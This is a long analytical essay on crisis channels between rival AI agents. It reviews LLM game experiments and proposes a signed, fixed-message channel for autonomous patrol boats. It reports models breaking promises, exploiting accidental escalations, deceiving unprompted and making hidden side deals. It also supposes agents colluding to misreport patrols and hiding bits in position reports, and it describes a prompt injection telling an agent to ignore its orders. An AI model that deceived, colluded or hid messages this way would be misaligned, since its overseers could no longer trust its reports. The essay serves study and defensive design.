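Opponents learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats. In games without a deadline, it kept threatening and then holding back, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, its average action rose from 78 points to 200, and it won six out of eight. Opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" 67 per cent of the time in these games, up from 43 per cent.

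In one game with a deadline, discounting its opponent's announcements proved disastrous for Gemini. On turn 18 of 20, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it announced a series of nuclear strikes and chose them, and a simulated accident then escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not doing what it said. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but its last announcement was true. Gemini may not have seen that announcement in time, since Payne's appendices are inconsistent about whether announcements arrive before the other side acts. If they arrive afterwards, announcements in this game could build a reputation but could not warn the other side of an attack.

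The effect of deadlines fits the repeated-game condition, under which a player who doesn't expect to use the channel again has little to lose by lying. But the stories given to the models in the deadline games also differed. In one, a first strike was the only way to survive, and in another, defeat meant the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

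### Accidents that nobody explained

The accidents in Payne's experiment come closest to what a crisis channel is for. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The program informed only the model whose action it had replaced. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

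The prompts invited the models to consider disclosing their accidents, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents took the accidents for aggression. Claude reasoned that one of its accidents might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, and Gemini decided to take advantage of looking more reckless than it was.

That result is bleak, but the rules gave the models little reason to admit that an escalation was accidental. An accidental escalation could win territory. The opponent couldn't check a claim that it was accidental, and a real aggressor would have made the same claim, so staying silent was sensible. The experiment doesn't show what the same models would do if both stood to lose from a misunderstanding and one could show the other a log.

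Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave agents a better reason to explain themselves. Two agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other nothing. Each choice had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed by the program, so an agent could defect without meaning to. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and every pairing of agents played 15 games with messages and 15 without. All the agents ran on Gemma 3, a fairly small Google model, but some were instructed to pursue their own score, some to be benevolent and some to deceive.

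After both agents had defected, messages raised the chance that a self-interested agent would return to cooperating from 9 per cent to 22 per cent. These agents broke only about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, so a partner could reasonably treat an occasional defection as a mistake. The agents told to deceive broke 84 per cent of theirs and used the channel to excuse intentional defections. This gained them little because their partners stopped cooperating.

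Even the deceivers' private written reasoning did not reveal their deception. A classifier based on the model's internal activity separated false promises from sincere ones perfectly, but the data included only 25 sincere promises. A rival is also unlikely to let its opponent look inside its model.

The experiment also gave agents no way to look up which of their own defections had been accidents, though a real crisis channel would need one. The history shown to each agent listed only the moves that the program had carried out, so even an honest agent could only guess.

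### Better play without better information

Messages helped most when nobody gained by lying. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a pilot with a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. Four models never cooperated when they could not communicate. When each could send one word beforehand, they cooperated 96.7 per cent of the time. Farrell and Rabin's argument would predict this, since a player who means to cooperate wants the others to know it.

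In harder games, it is less clear that the messages themselves improved the outcomes. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents chose each period between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for an agent was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. With four models and 80 games in each condition, 65 per cent of games ended in war when the agents could not communicate and 42.5 per cent when they could.

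However, an agent could read its opponent's messages only from the second period onwards, and nearly all the wars began in the first:

| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 80 | 80 |
| Wars in the first period | 51 | 33 |
| Games still at peace after it | 29 | 47 |
| Later wars | 1 | 1 |

Almost all of the difference arose in the first period, before any agent had read a message. After that, peace held almost every time, with or without messages. Agents that knew they could talk may have expected a longer and friendlier game, or the mention of messages in their instructions may have made cooperation seem the natural choice. Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict through signalling and reciprocity, but these figures better support the idea that having a channel changed the opening move.

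Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 ten-round games with four small models. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. They also cooperated more and scored higher with messages. Two of the four models account for most of the improvement. Without messages, these two usually switched moves every round, even in a game where one move was always better. Part of the steadying effect on them may have come from having messages at all, whatever the messages said. An experiment on crisis channels has to rule this out, because otherwise an effect that any message would have had could be mistaken for an effect of honest warnings.

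### Who can punish a liar

Deceivers gained much more from deception in groups. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had four agents share a stock of apples. An agent could harvest, which earned it apples, or clean up waste, which earned it nothing but kept the apples growing for everyone. One deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the other agents' earnings fell from 2.14 each to 1.38. The deceiver had promised to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested.

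The deceiver was just as dishonest in the two-player game, but there its partner could stop cooperating with it. In the group, the honest agents could punish it only by letting the waste pile up, which would have hurt them too. The hospitals on the United Nations list in Syria were in a similar position. A crisis channel between two rivals is more like the two-player game, if each rival can withhold something from the other.

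Private messages may also reduce cooperation. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested six models in groups of five. In each round an agent could put up to 20 tokens into a common pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. On average, agents contributed something 59 per cent of the time without messages, 92 per cent with public messages and 70 per cent with private messages only. But the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 55.5 per cent without messages to 31.5 per cent with private messages.

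Private messages in the token game hid side deals from the players those deals would hurt, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the experience of the American and Soviet navies, whose admirals were franker in private. The admirals' privacy shut out a public at home that gave them a reason to lie. The result is also uncertain because in another part of the same study, Gemini contributed 96 per cent of the time in silence under what appear to be the same conditions. That is a 40-point difference in the baseline, so the apparent harm from private messages could be partly chance.

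Models also break promises when nobody has told them to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models a public announcement of their next move in a one-off game, then let them choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it sounds, because the experimenters had written the announcements and reputation could not matter in a one-off game. Most of the models' written reasoning showed no sign that they knew they were breaking a promise, which is more worrying for a crisis channel. An agent could mislead a rival without planning to, by working out its best move again after sending the message.

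*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) likewise found that agents competing for resources lied without explicit permission. Communication between the agents did more to change the form of their conflict than to reduce it.

### A warning needs someone to act on it

Poor communication can cause harm even among agents on the same side. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a cost target that made this impossible, so the agents had to decide which target mattered more.

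Teams let more patients go untreated than single agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent looked after its own part of the program, and agents that noticed a danger to patients often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job.

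A group chat narrowed the gap for two models but did not reliably close it. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked for three of the five models but unevenly for the other two. The only measure that worked reliably on this task was naming a safety lead and having the project manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

These teams had no enemies, so the experiment cannot show whether rivals would believe each other. It is relevant to what happens after a message arrives. If no agent had the job of acting on a rival's warning, a team of AI agents could lose it, as the Russian government lost Norway's rocket notice in 1995.

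### From games to working systems

The percentages in these studies are poor predictions of how an AI agent would behave while running a company's network or steering a ship. Payne ran only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three that played. The scenarios also pushed the models hard toward escalation. One said that success required "decisive nuclear action", so the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons partly reflects how well they followed the prompt. A deployed agent would usually have limits on what its software could do, and people or other programs monitoring it.

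The games are still relevant despite those safeguards. They show that a model can announce one thing and do another without being told to deceive, and that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to the next. Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged it. An owner testing an agent for a crisis channel would therefore need to test it under time pressure and when it has a lot to gain from lying.

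Comparisons within a study are more useful than its raw rates, because the same model plays with and without messages and any oddities of the prompt affect both conditions. These comparisons can still mislead, as the early wars in Chupilkin's games show. Srinivasan and colleagues' results probably carry over best to real use, since companies already use teams of agents to write software.

### A direct test

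No published experiment appears to have given distrustful agents a crisis channel separate from their ordinary messages. The closest experiment, by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, gave agents one channel for all messages and no way to verify them.

A direct test could use two agents from different developers that play a repeated crisis game. War should leave both worse off than any peaceful outcome, to give them the shared interest that Payne's rules lacked. On one move in ten, the program would replace an agent's choice with a more aggressive one and record this in a log that the agent could read. The agents would not know when the game would end. They could always send ordinary messages, in which they could say anything. Only the crisis channel would change:

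| Condition | What the crisis channel carries |
|---|---|
| No channel | Nothing |
| Test messages only | Fixed texts with no information about the game |
| Unchecked reports | A form that says which move was an accident |
| Checked reports | The same form, which the receiver can usually compare with the log before its next move |

The test messages would show how much of any benefit comes merely from having a channel. The check should sometimes miss false reports, because an experiment can't test the honesty of agents that can never get away with lying. In some games, a disguised attack should bring a large reward after a long run of routine reports, to test whether agents that had been truthful for 20 rounds would lie in the next.

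Researchers would measure honesty on the channel by how often an agent reports a real accident and how often it passes off a deliberate attack as one. The channel is informative only if the first rate is well above the second. To measure accidental escalation, they would count how often an accident led to retaliation and then to war. They could schedule accidents for the same turns in every condition, so that chance would not favour any one condition.

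The test could also examine Downs and Jones's idea of separate reputations, which the historical cases leave uncertain. Researchers could have one agent lie about its aims in ordinary messages but report its accidents truthfully, and see whether the other agent still believed the reports. They could then repeat the test with a more honest agent, a comparison historians can't make for the Russian defence ministry in the Syrian war.

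This experiment would need more games than Payne played. Suppose that 40 per cent of games ended in accidental war without the channel and 25 per cent with it. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 150 games in each condition for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, or about 600 games across all four conditions. That is feasible, since Lorè and colleagues ran more than 30 times as many. If agents still retaliated after verifying in the log that an event was an accident, the problem would be how they choose their moves, and a more trustworthy channel would not fix it.

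## Designing a crisis channel between AI systems

Engineers who want rival machines to warn each other of accidents can start from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) that airliners carry. When two aircraft are on a collision course, their TCAS units coordinate which will climb and which will descend, without a person relaying the messages. TCAS follows fixed rules and contains no AI, but airlines all over the world rely on it, regardless of relations between their governments.

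### How two aircraft agree

TCAS sends out a radio signal about once a second. Radio transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude, and TCAS calculates their distance and closing speed. It needs no help from the ground. If another aircraft comes too near, the pilots first hear "Traffic, traffic". If the danger continues, they get an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

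Two aircraft that both climbed might still collide, so their TCAS units have to choose opposite directions. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, one unit usually detects the danger slightly before the other. It chooses the direction that best fits the positions of the two aircraft, then sends a message that rules out the same choice for the other. If it chooses to climb, for example, the other can only descend. Each unit checks for such a message before choosing and obeys any it finds. Both repeat their messages at least once a second until the danger has passed.

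Occasionally both units select the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft with the lower transponder identification number then keeps its direction, and the other reverses.

According to the guide, the usual word for this process, "coordination", is misleading because the aircraft only announce what they will do and never negotiate. An announcement is enough because neither crew could gain from a false one. In the cheap-talk model, the distance between what the two sides want, b, is practically zero. Pilots also don't mind losing the tie-break, since they hardly care whether they go up or down. Rival navies would care a great deal about which of them always had to give way.

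### Two authorities over Überlingen

TCAS failed to prevent a collision on the night of 1 July 2002, although the units on both aircraft gave correct instructions. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both aircraft noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

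The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German accident investigator. The cockpit recording, reproduced in an appendix, includes the remarks "It says climb" and "He is guiding us down". The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's first TCAS instruction to descend, and all 71 people on board died.

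The controller did not know which TCAS instructions either crew had received. According to BFU's table of the last moments, the Boeing's pilots reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision. Another controller, in Karlsruhe, had received an automatic warning more than two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but Aviation Safety Network records that no call got through.

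Training objectives that ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, sent out in 1997 already told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the aircraft collided, describes an earlier encounter in which a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions. But BFU found the rules as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory, so a crew could reasonably have been unsure whether to obey TCAS or the controller.

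The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even when a controller contradicts them, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft but may still tell the crew about other traffic. A channel between AI systems needs a similar rule, because a commander who cannot see what the two systems have just agreed may order one of them to do the opposite.

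### Forged signals and aircraft that hide

TCAS also accepts the signals it receives without verifying them. In January 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025) that an attacker with suitable radio equipment could send false positions to an aircraft. These could make nonexistent aircraft appear on the pilots' display and might trigger instructions to climb or descend. CISA knew of no fix for this flaw. A second flaw, which upgrades can remove, would let an attacker pose as a ground station and switch the instructions off.

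The danger to passengers is small for now. Researchers showed that the attacks work in a laboratory, but CISA thought them unlikely outside one and knew of no attempts to use them. Few people have both the skill and a reason to misdirect an airliner. A navy facing a rival's patrol boats would have a reason to mount a similar attack and the money to acquire the skill.

TCAS stops working as a channel between aircraft when one crew no longer wants the other to know its position. EUROCONTROL's guide advises fighter pilots who need to approach an airliner unseen to switch off every civil transponder signal, which prevents TCAS from detecting them. There are good reasons for doing this, such as a suspected hijacking.

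TCAS messages would be dangerous between enemies because an aircraft that receives one gives up half its choices. A hostile sender could use a stream of them to force an opponent down. Rival AI systems therefore need messages that convey information or requests and leave the receiver free to refuse.

### Rules for machines at sea

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, proposed rules for such encounters in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their autonomous incidents agreement would do for uncrewed ships and aircraft what the 1972 naval agreement did for crewed ones. It is meant to make accidental escalation less likely and to reduce doubt about whether a person intended a machine's actions.

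Much of the 1972 text would need rewriting. It requires pilots to approach ships with caution, which an experienced officer understands but a programmer has to turn into numbers. Autonomous boats would also probably strengthen the old Soviet case for fixed distances, because software can keep a boat exactly 500 metres away and a rival's radar can check that it did. However, a hostile commander would then know exactly how close a boat may come without breaking the rules.

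The machines also need a way to report faults, because set distances don't help when a machine breaks down and can't keep them.

### A jammed rudder, second by second

Suppose two rival navies, one northern and one southern, patrol a disputed line at sea with armed, uncrewed boats, each steered by an AI agent. A northern boat's rudder jams, and the boat turns across the line at 10 metres a second (about 20 knots) towards a stationary southern boat 1,500 metres away. The southern boat's orders allow it to fire on any armed boat that crosses the line. To be sure of stopping an attacker, it must fire before the attacker comes within 500 metres.

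| Second | Distance | What happens | What southern radar can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 m | The rudder jams and the northern boat turns | The turn |
| 3 | 1,470 m | The northern boat sends "unintended movement" | The movement, but not its cause |
| 4 | 1,460 m | It sends its position and "hold fire for 60 seconds" | The position |
| 5 | 1,450 m | The southern boat replies "holding until second 65" | |
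| 15 | 1,350 m | The northern boat cuts its engine and reports this | That the boat is slowing |
| 45 | 1,200 m | The northern boat comes to rest | That it has stopped |
| 65 | 1,200 m | The hold ends, and officers arrange a tow | That it is still at rest |

The words "unintended movement" are weak evidence of a fault, since an attacker would send them too. The southern navy can check the reported position, but a match shows only that the sender knows where the boat is. Seeing the boat stop its engine should persuade the navy. Suppose the navy at first thinks a fault and an attack equally likely, and that 95 per cent of faulty boats and 90 per cent of attacking ones would send the first message. That message raises its confidence in a fault to only 51 per cent. If 80 per cent of faulty boats could then stop, and only 4 per cent of attackers would, seeing the boat stop raises that confidence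 to about 95 per cent.

The request to hold fire is useful because it gives the boat time to stop. The southern boat can afford to agree if

T ≤ (d − d₀) / v,

where T is the length of the hold, d the distance to the approaching boat, d₀ the distance at which waiting becomes too dangerous, and v the speed at which the boat is closing. Here that gives (1,460 − 500) / 10, or 96 seconds, so 60 is safe. At 1,000 metres the limit would be 50 seconds, and the southern boat should refuse the request or offer a shorter hold. Since an attacker could accelerate after getting its answer, the hold must also end at once if the northern boat speeds up, fires or comes within 500 metres.

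A worse fault might leave the engine running. The northern boat could then send the message "you may disable this boat". An attacker would avoid sending it, but an honest navy would lose only a boat, because nobody is on board.

### Why the channel takes this form

The exchange needs only eight kinds of message. Five are "unintended movement", the position, the request to hold fire, and the two possible answers to that request. The other three report that the engine is off, give permission to disable the boat, and test the line. Because there are so few, engineers can try every combination before the boats go to sea. A small set also limits what a liar can gain. The most useful false message gives one boat 60 seconds, and the southern navy can limit that advantage further by requiring an officer's consent for any second hold.

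Each message carries a digital signature, which would defeat the kind of forgery CISA described. The northern navy keeps a secret key and gives the southern navy a matching public one. The northern navy computes each signature from the message and the secret key. The southern navy then checks the message and signature using the public key, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. The message must include the time and a serial number, because otherwise anybody who had recorded a genuine request to hold fire could replay it during an attack.

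A signature shows who sent a message, but only radar can show whether the position in it is true. Signatures also help settle later complaints about who sent a message, because the southern navy cannot have forged one that carries a valid northern signature. The 1963 hotline's encryption tapes could not have settled such a dispute, because both ends held the same tape and either could have produced the same text.

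Neither navy should be able to use the channel to bargain. If the northern navy could attach conditions to stopping its boat, it could use every jammed rudder to demand something, and the southern navy would start to doubt that the faults were real. The designers should therefore keep any software that negotiates or plans operations from writing to the channel. They could even have a simple program report faults instead of the AI agent. The program could compare the course the agent ordered with the boat's actual course, and send "unintended movement" when the two differ for more than two seconds. The agent would then find it harder to send a false report, though its owner could still rig the program.

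Both navies keep logs for their reviews, and each needs some assurance that the other has not edited its log afterwards. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. After each message mₙ, the device computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, mₙ),

so that every number depends on all the messages before it. If the navies exchange the latest number once a day, neither can later change an old entry without the other noticing. A log that was false when the device wrote it will still pass this check.

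Officers on both sides should receive a plain-language copy of every message as the boats exchange it. At Überlingen the controller depended on the Boeing's crew to tell him they were descending, and they did not radio him until 23 seconds after TCAS had ordered the descent.

Hourly test messages would show that the radios work, but not that a southern boat will hold its fire, which matters more. The navies could test this with drills in which one of them sends an unarmed boat across the line with its rudder locked, some time during an agreed week. Unlike the poems and short stories sent over the Moscow–Washington line, a drill creates a record about the message that would be sent in an emergency. Each drill needs only one boat, and more would add to the other side's worry that the drill could hide an attack, as Pakistan feared the Brasstacks exercise did.

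The designers also have to decide how a system should respond when it receives no message. Silence should not count as hostile, because a faulty patrol boat may have lost its radio along with its rudder, and a third party could start a fight by jamming the signal. In TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft, a unit that has received no message chooses its direction from the positions alone, as if the other aircraft had no TCAS. A patrol boat that hears nothing should likewise follow the orders it would have had without the channel, and the existence of the channel must not make those orders more aggressive.

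### CATALINK and equipment that both sides can inspect

A channel is little use if the equipment fails early in a crisis or if one side suspects the other of tampering with it. CATALINK, a proposed hotline for the leaders of nuclear powers, addresses both problems. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested the approach at a Stanford workshop in January 2019. *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, describes a design based on "radical simplicity".

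Leaders would write messages on a small device, the "puck", which has an open design and as few components as possible. The pucks would connect through a network called ROCCS, a mesh in which each radio passes messages on to the next. If one radio fails, messages take another route. The system is meant to work without the power grid, mobile phones or the internet, and to supplement existing hotlines.

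CATALINK is still a plan. Steins (2025) reports in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* that a workshop in November 2024 was still discussing how to build the network, and recommended consulting engineers from Russia and China. That advice seems right, since both countries might distrust an American device even if its design is open. Grosse's trial code for the puck, published in n2vi's *hotline*, has exchanged a few messages but is far from a finished product.

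The simplicity matters even more for AI. *Last Chance* points out that many modern components are too complex for anyone to rule out something malicious inside them. The problem is worse with a large AI model, because even its developers can't fully predict its behaviour. Rival navies could never approve each other's models, but they could approve a puck that holds the key, checks signatures and sends eight messages. The AI agent would sit outside the puck and could ask it to send a message, but couldn't change how it works.

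CATALINK's designers want to reserve it for heads of government and their official deputies. In n2vi's words, "any uncertainty about who speaks authoritatively for the country" would defeat the purpose. A patrol boat can't commit a country to anything, so messages on its channel should be limited just as strictly, binding only that boat and only for that minute.

### Whose reputation is it?

Reputation deters lying only if the liar expects to be around to suffer for it. Companies replace their AI models every few months, and a new model may behave differently from the last. In the repeated-game example, where the other side can usually check, reputation deters lies worth up to 7.2 periods of the channel's use. Suppose a period is a month, the reputation belongs to the model, and there is a one-in-four chance each month that the owner replaces the model. The weight δ then falls from 0.9 to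 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and the limit drops to about 1.7 periods.

The best remedy is to attach the reputation to the owner. The northern navy holds the key, so it is responsible for every message signed with that key, whichever model was steering the boat. The navy will still be there next year, and it has reason to test a new model carefully before trusting it with a boat. This restores the limit to 7.2 for lies the navy might order. It does less to deter a model from sending false reports against the navy's wishes, because the model may not care what its owner loses.

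Changing the model also makes the old record less informative. A southern officer who has seen 30 true reports from last year's model knows something about the northern navy's standards but little about this year's model. Downs and Jones made a similar exception for new governments. The northern navy could announce each change of model and run a few drills before its boats may again ask for the full 60 seconds. Navies may dislike revealing when they update their software, but the notice need only give the date.

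Another difficulty is that copies of one model may all send the same false report. Suppose that a model would send a false report in a certain situation one time in a hundred. If ten boats ran ten separately built models, the chance that all ten would send false reports at once would be tiny. If they run copies of the same model and receive the same information, the chance may be close to one in a hundred. In that case, a southern commander who sees ten boats confirm each other's reports may have little more evidence than one boat's report would provide.

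The southern navy can protect itself by granting a hold to only one boat at a time and sending simultaneous claims straight to an officer. An attacker would want many holds at once, but so would an honest navy that had just installed a faulty update on its whole fleet. In that case, the northern officers should stop every boat they can and give permission to disable the rest, which is expensive but hard to mistake for an attack.

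### Hostile text and private deals

Most AI agents today run on language models, which read instructions and information the same way. In an attack called prompt injection, a rival could send a message telling the agent to ignore its orders and switch off its radar, and the agent might obey. Fixed messages largely prevent this because the puck can reject anything that doesn't fit the format before the agent reads it. Explanations can go to officers over an ordinary line.

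A correctly formatted message can still do harm. TCAS would process the false positions described in CISA's warning as normal, and a patrol boat given similar false data might swerve to avoid a boat that was not there. The patrol boat should act on a reported position only when its own radar confirms it. Aviation has similar trouble with messages meant for people. In August, CISA (2026) issued an advisory about flaws in a data link that carries text between controllers and pilots.

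The channel could also let two agents work together against their owners. If each navy rewards its agent for quiet patrols, both agents could earn the reward by agreeing to stay away from the disputed water and report that they had searched it. No navy is known to have had this problem, but private messages seem to have made such side deals easier in the experiments with shared tokens.

Even with only eight fixed messages, an agent could hide information in the position it reports. If southern radar can't detect small errors, the agent might choose among 32 slightly different values for each of the two coordinates, which hides five bits in each. A report every five seconds would then carry 120 hidden bits a minute, enough for about 15 letters. The designers can prevent this by having the puck take the position directly from the navigation receiver and round it to the nearest 50 metres.

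Agents in sight of each other could still signal by the way they steer, and copies of the same model might cooperate without signalling at all. Using models from different developers on the two sides would help with the second risk, though neither navy is likely to tell the other which one it uses. Satellite images of the boats' actual routes would probably reveal a false patrol sooner than any study of the messages. If both navies became suspicious, they would have an unusual reason to compare records. The US–China channel for AI incidents might suit this, because it connects officials.

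### Seconds, and the people on the line

The patrol boats have a minute because they are slow. If the northern craft were a drone closing at 250 metres a second from the same distance, the longest safe hold would be under four seconds, too short for anyone to read, understand and answer a message. A minute's hold at that speed needs 15 kilometres of extra distance, so a rule that keeps fast aircraft well apart does more for human control than a faster message would. Computer networks have no such distance, but a program that receives a warning can cut off the affected machines for ten minutes while someone investigates, which is disruptive but easy to undo.

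People can also make some decisions beforehand. The southern officers in the example approved the rule months earlier, so they don't have to approve the hold while the boat is approaching. Letting a machine act alone is reasonable when the action only delays something, but much less so when it starts something. Aviation has partly adopted this approach. Pilots are supposed to begin responding to a first TCAS instruction within five seconds, and on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can carry it out. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, which cites Airbus, about a third of A320-family and A330 aircraft had that function switched on in September 2021.

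A person is more likely than an AI system to notice that a situation is not the one the designers had in mind. A patrol boat, for example, may meet refugees, a fishing boat under tow or a kind of fault that none of the eight messages describes. The obvious argument against involving people at all is the Überlingen collision, where the machines were right and a person contradicted them. But the comparison is limited, because TCAS handles one narrow problem that engineers have studied for decades, and neither aircraft is trying to deceive the other.

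A person can also make promises that a rival has some reason to believe. If an officer promises that the northern navy will keep its boats in port until it finds the fault, the officer can be dismissed for breaking that promise. The agent that steered the boat can only be replaced, which might have happened anyway. Governments also have political reasons to keep people involved, since Trump and Xi have agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

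Officers should be on the line from the first message, under a rule like the one for air traffic controllers. During a hold, an officer may pass on information, extend the hold or make the navy's own boat less dangerous. Officers may cancel the hold early only if the northern boat speeds up, fires or comes too close. Commanders would give up the right to shoot for a minute, and only while the approaching boat was still too far away to be sure of hitting anything, but some will object. The automated exchange ends after 65 seconds, and somebody at southern headquarters then has to pick up the telephone.
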